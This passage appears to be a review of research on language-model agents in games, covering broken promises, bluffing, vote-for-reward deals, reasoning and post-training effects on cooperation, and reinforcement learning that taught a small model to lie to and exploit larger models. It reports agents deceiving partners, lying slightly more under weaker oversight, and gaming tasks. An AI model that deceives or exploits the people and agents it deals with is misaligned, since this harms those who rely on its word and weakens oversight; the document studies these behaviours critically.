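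Their data fit this explanation poorly. The GPT agents broke 79% of their promises in these groups and the Claude agents only 14%, yet Llama did worse with the more honest partners. In the all-Llama groups, the agents heard each other announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway. Llama may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, in which case the other models profited from its cooperation without needing to deceive it. Neither explanation accounts for why Llama agents earned 2.85 more than their partners when two of them played with three GPT agents.

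### Talk, managers and oversight

Communication can also increase cooperation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. The table shows how often agents contributed anything when all five ran on the same model and had no manager. The researchers ran the version without messages in two separate experiments.

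| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 55.5% |

Claude scored 100% for cooperation without messages while giving only half its tokens, because any contribution counts as cooperation. With public messages, it gave all of them. The large differences between the first two columns for Gemini and DeepSeek show how unreliable a few trials can be. Private messages alone helped less than public ones, and Gemini's cooperation fell to 31.5% when it had only private messages.

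Qwen made 143 explicit promises (for example, to contribute 15 tokens) and broke 13.3% of them, or about 19. These promises must come from the experiments with messages, since agents in the first experiment could not communicate. Qwen kept the other 124 or so, although the paper describes it as completely deceptive. It looked less honest when the researchers also counted vaguer promises. With public messages and no manager, 33.5% of its messages containing a promise did not match what it gave.

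Seyedin and colleagues then added a manager who could see every contribution and spend tokens to punish or reward the others. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100%, and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager. The paper attributes these increases to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also send messages, while the baseline groups could not. Messages alone had raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, so the manager may have added little. Under a manager, 13% to 33% of Qwen's promises still did not match its contributions.

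The threat of punishment may matter even when nobody carries it out. When a manager running on Claude, Grok or GPT-4o led four Qwen workers, cooperation was between 91% and 95%, although these managers never punished or rewarded anyone. Each pairing had only two trials.

Agents also lied slightly more under weaker oversight. When everyone could see who had been punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When targets did not learn who had punished them, these models' rates of broken promises were 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%, respectively. Qwen's rate barely changed, from 21.4% to 21.7%. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty, so these small increases are weak evidence that oversight keeps models honest.

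Paying elected managers five extra tokens per round led more models to offer private deals, usually a reward in exchange for a vote. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered such deals. With the salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, while GPT-4o still offered none. The agents honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. A manager who accepts a vote and then withholds the reward is exploiting the voter, who cannot take the vote back.

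### Attacks that agents announce

Threats can be cheap talk too. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, an agent could declare which neighbour it would attack next turn, or that it would attack nobody.

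The agents' next actions contradicted 44% of their declarations when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. Most of the false declarations were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and did not make it, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of all declarations.

Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations. This is the most clearly exploitative type, because the victim may have lowered its defences. However, the figure is a share of all declarations, including threats. If agents rarely promised peace, they could have broken a large share of those promises and the percentage would still be small. Dividing by the number of peace promises would show how often agents broke them.

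Declarations helped the group last, even though some were false, but fewer of its members survived. The resource ran out in 7% of simulations with declarations and 40% of those without. The average share of agents that survived fell from 65% without declarations to 35% with them, and attacks rose slightly.

### Intent, inconsistency or obedience

A mismatch between words and actions does not prove an intention to deceive. In the game with declared attacks, a whole turn passed between an agent's declaration and its action. An agent might sensibly have called off its attack because a neighbour built up its army in the meantime, but Bhandary and colleagues would have counted this as a bluff.

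A better test removes the model's chance to change plans after sending a message. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 older models choose an action and then write a message about it to the other player, who had not yet moved. They compared a game in which misleading the other player benefited the model with games in which it brought little or no benefit. In another version, the other player moved first, so a lie could not influence that player's choice. All the models misstated their actions in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it was useful, a pattern that random inconsistency would not produce.

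Taylor and Bergen call a false message deceptive if the recipient's belief in it would help the model achieve its instructed goal. This definition avoids claims about intent, which suits the study of exploitation because the recipient loses the same amount whether or not the model meant to deceive.

Private plans seem to offer more direct evidence of intent. In the ten-round games, more than 90% of the promises that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke in the diner's dilemma contradicted the agent's plan when they were made. But the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. It also showed agents their plans again before they acted. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises contradicted its plan. In the rest, it announced what it had planned and then did something else after hearing the other players.

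Explanations written after the choice are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken promises in the one-round games, and about half did not mention the promise. They conclude that most of the models break promises without expressing any awareness of it, but their counts support this for only four of the nine models. For the other five, more than half the explanations at least acknowledged the change.

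Even a model's explanation of why it chose to lie can be invented. After catching five fish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced zero to encourage the others to catch more, but the researchers had assigned the announcement.

The models probably told many of the lies because they were following instructions. Shi and colleagues told the models in both studies to maximise their payoffs, and Seyedin and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own earnings. In the game with declared attacks, permission to lie raised false declarations by 21 percentage points. Training can also lead models to lie without any such instruction. For example, reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, can teach a bargaining agent to misstate its position.

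How a company should fix the problem depends on the cause. An agent that changes its plans needs a way to withdraw an announcement before others rely on it. An agent that lies because its instructions mention only earnings may need an explicit instruction to keep its word. None of these studies tested that instruction on promises models had written themselves.

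## What reasoning and post-training change

A model that works out the consequences of each move before answering is more likely to find that defecting would earn it more. Two studies from 2025 concluded that reasoning makes language models less cooperative, but later comparisons only partly support this. Developers also tend to change other parts of a model's training when they add reasoning, so it is hard to tell which change affected cooperation.

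### The case that reasoning lowers cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, in one round of the four-player public goods game described earlier. Each player either keeps or contributes all 100 of their points, and the pot doubles.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write out a list of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before choosing. Most of the drop in cooperation appeared by five or six steps, and with 15 steps the model contributed in only 33% of trials. In another test, they asked GPT-4o to reflect on the outcomes after its first answer and respond again, which lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

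Neither test isolates the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one five-step example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the instructions had set no such goal. A request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong, and a model that starts at 96% can rise by at most four points but has far more room to fall. Asking a model that usually defects to reconsider would have been a useful control.

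Li and Shirado also compared models from four developers with and without reasoning, using 100 trials for each figure.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
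| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude barely changed in the two social dilemmas. Models can also defect without a reasoning stage, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers only switched on a setting in the same model. The other three rows compare separate models, which Li and Shirado assume share much of their training.

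Reasoning did not always make models easier to exploit or more tolerant of unfairness. As a responder in the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 demanded at least 22% of the sum on average, compared with 10% for V3. R1 also kept more than V3 as dictator. In contrast, o1 accepted slightly lower offers than GPT-4o and was less willing to pay to punish a player who had taken points from someone else (59%, compared with 98% for GPT-4o).

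Li and Shirado had groups of four agents, mixing GPT-4o and o1, play a ten-round public goods game without telling the models how many rounds there would be. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o responded by contributing less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Groups with two of each ended below 50% cooperation, and groups with more o1 agents earned less.

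Groups of only o1 earned an average of 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932. These totals appear to count only the points that contributions created. Each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's total, so four players who always contributed for ten rounds would create 4,000. Including the points that players received at the start of each round raises the totals to 4,740 and 7,932, which reduces the ratio between them from about five to about 1.7.

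### When players can punish free-riders

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pot, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result among the members. In the sanctioning institution, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave the target 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. Each agent would finish a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did.

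The table counts an agent as free-riding when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
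| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, whereas they should fall if reasoning itself causes selfishness. This trend is weak evidence, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, compared with five for each of the other models.

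Contributions also do not explain who earned the most. High-effort o3-mini's contributions should have produced an average payoff of about 47.5 tokens (40 + 0.6 × 12.57), but its agents earned only 37.0. Punishment probably accounts for the gap, since each token spent on it reduces the group's total by 4, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o mini also lost about 7.5 tokens per round in this way and earned less than o1-preview, although it never free-rode.

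People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama contributed slightly more than people did and relied almost entirely on rewards. By contrast, o1-mini often avoided the sanctioning institution, and in one explanation it wrote that it could maximise its payoff by contributing nothing where nobody could punish it. This explanation clearly describes free-riding, but it does not show that the reasoning caused the choice.

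### The same model with and without reasoning

The 2025 results did not hold for the three pairs of models in Affonso's larger set of repeated games. The table shows how often each version cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
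| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

The overall differences for Claude and Gemini are within the margin of error. R1 cooperated more than V3, but only because it more often kept cooperating after a partner defected, which makes it easier to exploit. However, all three reasoning versions scored higher in games that test how many steps ahead a player thinks.

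The versions without a thinking mode also wrote some text about their choice in each round, so Affonso compared shorter with longer reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning. A few sentences may be enough to produce most of the effect. The games were also repeated, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this more directly by comparing how the same models played when they wrote out a chain of thought and when they gave only their final move. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, where both players do well if both claim a high amount but each can gain by undercutting the other. After every round there was a 99% chance of another, up to 500 rounds. The prompt instructed the models to pursue long-term rewards.

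When Llama 3.3 70B could see the last 80 rounds of the trust game, it cooperated 100% of the time without a chain of thought and 6.9% with one. Cooperation fell by up to 77.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 64.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Liu and colleagues report the game in which each model lost the most cooperation, so these are worst cases. In the other three games, Llama cooperated 100% of the time even with a chain of thought and the same 80-round record.

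Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the record shown to the models with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. They suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning lists past defections, which makes further retaliation easier to justify. If so, the drop in cooperation reflects a loss of trust between the two players more than an attempt by one to exploit the other.

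### Newer reasoning models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason before answering. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. It received information about the partner's reputation before the game and a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round.

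The newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds. The older ones ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5, so cooperation did not generally decline. The newer models were selective, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous partner, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and 18% of the time with one whose strategy was designed to extract more than its share.

The final round shows who exploited the generous partner. These figures pool the published counts for all reputations and expressions.

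| Developer | Older model: final-round cooperation | Newer model: final-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

GPT-5.2 defected in all ten games with a partner that had a good reputation and cooperative expressions. It had put the likelihood that this partner would cooperate at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was not defending itself against an expected defection. People cooperated in 52% of final rounds with the same kind of partner.

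The comparison cannot show that reasoning caused these changes. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and post-training. In addition, the newer models' prompts made them explain every decision, while the older models did so only in separate runs.

Results from a "harmony game" also suggest that training mattered. In this game, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. When de Melo and colleagues set the newer models' reasoning effort to the minimum, they still cooperated in all but one round, so the improvement did not depend on long reasoning during the game.

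The older models' mistakes are also a reason to question whether reasoning makes generous models greedy. Some older models defected in the harmony game, either to match a partner's defection or because they misread the payoffs. If similar confusion made them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, later models could be cooperating less partly because they understand the game better.

### When selfish reasoning leads to cooperation

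In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time. The exception was the much older GPT-4o.

The researchers then told the models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but went back to defecting at higher levels.

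A purely selfish calculation can produce this switch. Many models treated the similarity score as the probability, p, that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the standard payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the expected payoffs are:

cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defect: 1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1

Cooperating is then better whenever p is above one third. If the model instead assumes that a player who does not match it will do the opposite, defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), and cooperating is better only when p is above about 71%.

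This reasoning treats the model's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. It is controversial because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to cooperate. The models' written reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. Higher reasoning effort brought their behaviour closer to a formal version of this argument, so more reasoning can increase cooperation when a selfish player has a reason to cooperate.

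Poor cooperation can result from misjudging a partner rather than from selfishness. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini did worse with more reasoning effort because they more often wrongly assumed that their partner would follow the same convention.

Reasoning models also differ from one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined agents' private notes in a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 wrote explicitly about withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Outside these games, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort made models only slightly more likely to exploit flaws in their tasks, though every model had exceptions.

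Li and Shirado suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to cooperate by default, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive tendency from the poker programs where they originated. This is speculative and fits their own data poorly, because DeepSeek-V3 defected without a reasoning stage and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating despite having one. A simpler possibility is that reasoning makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal it has adopted. Testing this would require varying the goal and the amount of reasoning separately in one fixed model. De Melo and colleagues call for part of that experiment, in which the amount of reasoning varies across several levels.

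### Post-training and predictions of human choices

Post-training might change play even in models that do not reason at length. However, the largest comparison of base and post-trained models, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), measures how well models predict people's decisions rather than how the models themselves play. It used 120 pairs of open-weight models and 10,050 decisions that people had made in games.

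For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the record of the game so far. They read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", without having it write anything. They judged the better model in each pair by how strongly its probabilities correlated with what people did. They left out pairs that put too little probability on valid answers and pairs in which neither model predicted people well.

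| Type of decision | Pairs where base model predicted better | Pairs where post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted play better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons in multi-round games. But in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, post-trained models predicted the first round better and fell behind only once the players had a shared history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of or textbooks recommend. Such models would fail to predict the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds.

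In some games, the count of wins overstates the difference. Base models' typical advantage in correlation was only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated matrix games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining, depending on model size. The 235 results are also not independent, because many models belong to the same families and all were tested on the same human decisions. Base models still won by five to one when both versions received identical plain text, so the prompt's format does not explain the result.

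None of this shows whether post-training makes a model more exploitative. Suppose one model assigns cooperation probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% to three human decisions, and another assigns 30%, 20% and 10%. Their correlations with the human choices are identical because correlation ignores a constant difference, but if each model acted on its probabilities, the first would cooperate far more often. The models in the study also never encountered the results of their own moves, because each record contained what a person had done.

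In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much wider set of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses better than nearly all of their post-trained versions. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. The gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

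Unlike Shapira and colleagues, Binz and colleagues found some loss in every area they examined. This may be partly because their measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a person defects, a model that gave cooperation a probability of 99% receives a penalty of −ln(0.01), or 4.6, while one that gave it 60% receives 0.9. But greater confidence does not fully explain the loss, because the post-trained models' most likely answers matched people less well than they would have if only confidence had changed.

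Post-training can narrow a model's behaviour in this way by design. In a standard form of training on human preferences, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Suppose a base model would cooperate 60% of the time and retaliate 40%, and cooperation earns a reward higher by 2β. The odds of cooperating rise from 1.5 to about 11, which makes its probability 92%. If the reward favoured retaliation by the same amount, cooperation would fall to about 17%. The formula explains why behaviour becomes more uniform, but the direction depends on what the training rewards.

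Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on data from psychology experiments. It predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training data.

### What would show that training causes cooperation

Comparisons between developers cannot show which training method causes cooperation, because developers also differ in pretraining data and model size. This weakens Affonso's suggestion that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using written principles to guide training, explains why its models behave consistently.

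In a convincing experiment, researchers would train several copies of one base model that differ only in the method under test. A control group would get the same amount of training on neutral material, and the researchers would repeat the process with different random seeds. All the copies would then play the same partners under several prompts. If the copies trained with the method consistently cooperated more than the others, the researchers could conclude that the method caused the increase.

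A high cooperation rate can also mean that a model is easy to exploit, so the experiment would need the other measures described earlier, such as both players' payoffs. It would also need a game like the harmony game to check that the model understands the rules.

Liu and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they trained Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term consequences. All the training examples came from the public goods game. The table shows how often the model cooperated when it could see 80 previous rounds.

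| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

This is good evidence that training can make a model cooperate, even in games it did not train on. It is weaker evidence that reasoning about the future was responsible. The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples without the long-term reasoning would test this. The trained model also played only copies of itself in these tests, so its near-total cooperation does not show how it would respond to a partner that tried to exploit it.

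## Reinforcement learning inside the games

A company could use reinforcement learning to make its model a better negotiator, by having it play thousands of bargaining games with its winnings as the reward. If the model's partner learns the same way, both can stop cooperating and earn less than they did at the start, even though each update is meant to raise the agent's own payoff.

### Rewarding each player's own payoff

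Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small open-weight models in this way on three two-player games. Their method compares each game with others that began identically. The researchers ran groups of games with the same chance events, such as the same hands dealt in each round, so any difference in payoff came from the players' choices. If G is what an agent earns from a given round onwards, with later rounds counting slightly less, then

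advantage = G − average G in the other games of the group

Suppose an agent earns 60, 50 and 40 points in a group of three games. Its advantages are 15, 0 and −15, so the update makes the agent more likely to write what it wrote in the first game and less likely to write what it wrote in the third.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that happens to defect on a cooperating partner gets 5 points instead of 3, so training makes defection more likely unless the partner already retaliates in later rounds. The partner is a copy of the same model, so it becomes more likely to defect too. The update treats the partner's play as fixed, so it does not account for the cooperation each agent will lose as the other learns to defect.

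The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the moves called A and B, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and fell towards it. In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players knew all the values. The agents learned to claim as many items as they could, even those worth more to their partner.

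In the second and third games, some models had no cooperation for the training to remove. Only the Qwen models ever earned more than greedy players would, and their earnings soon fell back. The Llama and Gemma models began by playing badly and went straight to greedy play.

### Trust-and-Split

The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each of ten rounds, each player receives a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see. They have ten coins to divide, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim between zero and ten coins at the same time. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so they can find out if the other player lied.

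If the players claim *a* and *b* coins, the first receives

10*a* / max(10, *a* + *b*)

Each player gets the coins they claim if the claims total ten or less. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the winning hand claims ten and the other claims none, they get 100 and 0 points, an average of 50. Each player can expect the winning hand half the time, so over many rounds both do better by letting the coins go to whoever values them more.

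The table shows what two fixed strategies would earn per round if the players had the winning hand equally often. A sharer claims ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one, while a greedy player always claims ten.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer | Sharer | 50 | 50 |
| Sharer | Greedy | 25 | 52.5 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

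A player earns 2.5 points more by being greedy than by sharing, whatever the partner does, but each player earns 22.5 points less when both are greedy than when both share. Training each agent on its own payoff still led both to be greedy. The agents usually told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. These cooperative agents averaged 49.9 points with each other, but 17.5 against the greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. A perfect sharer would have earned 25 against a greedy player, so the cooperative agents must sometimes have claimed fewer than ten coins even when they held the winning hand.

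### Exploiting a larger model

In the next experiment, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model about 17 times its size, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their payoffs kept growing.

The Qwen agent sometimes lied about whose hand had won. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it told GPT-OSS that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to Qwen. GPT-OSS accepted this and claimed less. In a published example, GPT-OSS's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether Qwen was lying.

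Lying probably worked here because GPT-OSS treated the lies as true and did not learn from the games. An agent gains nothing by lying to a greedy partner that claims every coin regardless of what it is told, which may be why the agents trained against copies of themselves stayed honest.

Another Qwen agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran this experiment only once. The run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and $300 in access fees, so finding a weakness in a commercial model can be cheap. GPT-5 nano used low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not test whether more reasoning would have helped it detect the lies.

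### Advantage Alignment

An agent can avoid mutual greed if its training accounts for how its actions affect its partner's future behaviour. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Agents trained with an early method learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that requires less computation, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks.

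If A(t) is the agent's own advantage in round t and B(t) is its partner's, the update gives the agent's action this credit:

credit = A(t) + βγ × B(t) × [γA(t − 1) + γ²A(t − 2) + …]

The first term is the ordinary update. The second term encourages actions that benefit the partner if the agent has done well in earlier rounds, and discourages them if it has done badly. γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the effect.

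Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 4 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2, with no rounds before it, the second term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × 1.8 = 3.24. The total credit is 2.24, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the credit is −4.24 and cooperation becomes less likely. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that rule.

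If β is too small, the agents become greedy. A large β can reward agents for doing badly themselves, because the second term is a product and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greed in each game.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times with this method. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

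| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained agents lost much less to greedy players than the unconditional cooperators did, but they exploited those cooperators to some extent. The averages include two of the eight runs that ended in greedy play. If those two runs played like the purely greedy agents, the other six would have averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44. The two failed runs may therefore explain most of the exploitation in this game.

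They do not explain all of it in the game with hats, books and balls, where agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators, which got 102.7. After the same rough correction, the six better runs still have about 131 points to the cooperators' 114. Full cooperation would have given each player about 128, so these agents gained at their partners' expense. This kind of training does little to discourage exploitation when the partner never retaliates.

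Piche and colleagues then trained new agents, rewarded only for their own payoff, against fixed copies of the Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate because they could not earn more by exploiting these partners. This test is better evidence of robustness than matches against simple defectors, but it covers only one way of searching for weaknesses.

When told to play tit-for-tat, an untrained model did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

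### What the method needs and where it fails

Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times. The table shows the average reward per round when the agents played against themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
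| No comparison within groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, the agent became greedy in every run. In the full method, the agent played half of its training games against earlier versions of itself. These opponents kept it from becoming greedy in the game with hats, books and balls but made little difference in the other games. The comparison within groups mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where messages and hidden hands make payoffs vary more.

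The method did not transfer easily to another model. With the same settings, Olmo3 7B failed in all three Trust-and-Split runs and began to produce malformed text after about 400 steps. Different settings might have helped, but the researchers did not tune them for Olmo3. All the games had only two players. Training also requires information about how well the partner is doing, which competing companies may not want to reveal. The finished agent does not need it.

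### Steering a partner that learns

Opponent shaping can also be used to exploit other agents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B, the shaper, to influence how another copy learned. The pair played five matches of 20 rounds. The learner updated after every match to increase its own payoff, while the shaper updated only after all five, based on its total payoff. Training could therefore reward the shaper for giving up points in one match if this made the learner easier to exploit in the next.

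The shaper also received a running count of each outcome since the first match, so it could track changes in the learner's behaviour. It had no access to the learner's parameters.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each. A shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, so the shaper must have defected while its partner cooperated in about 97% of rounds.

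The learner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then kept it steady for a while so that the learner would continue to cooperate, and finally reduced it further. By then, the learner may have tried defection too rarely to learn that it earned more points, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

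Extra information alone did not produce the effect. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current match, both players still earned 1 point. Shaping also worked, but less well, when the prompt listed the payoffs in a table. The shaper then earned 3.50 points and the learner earned 0.53.

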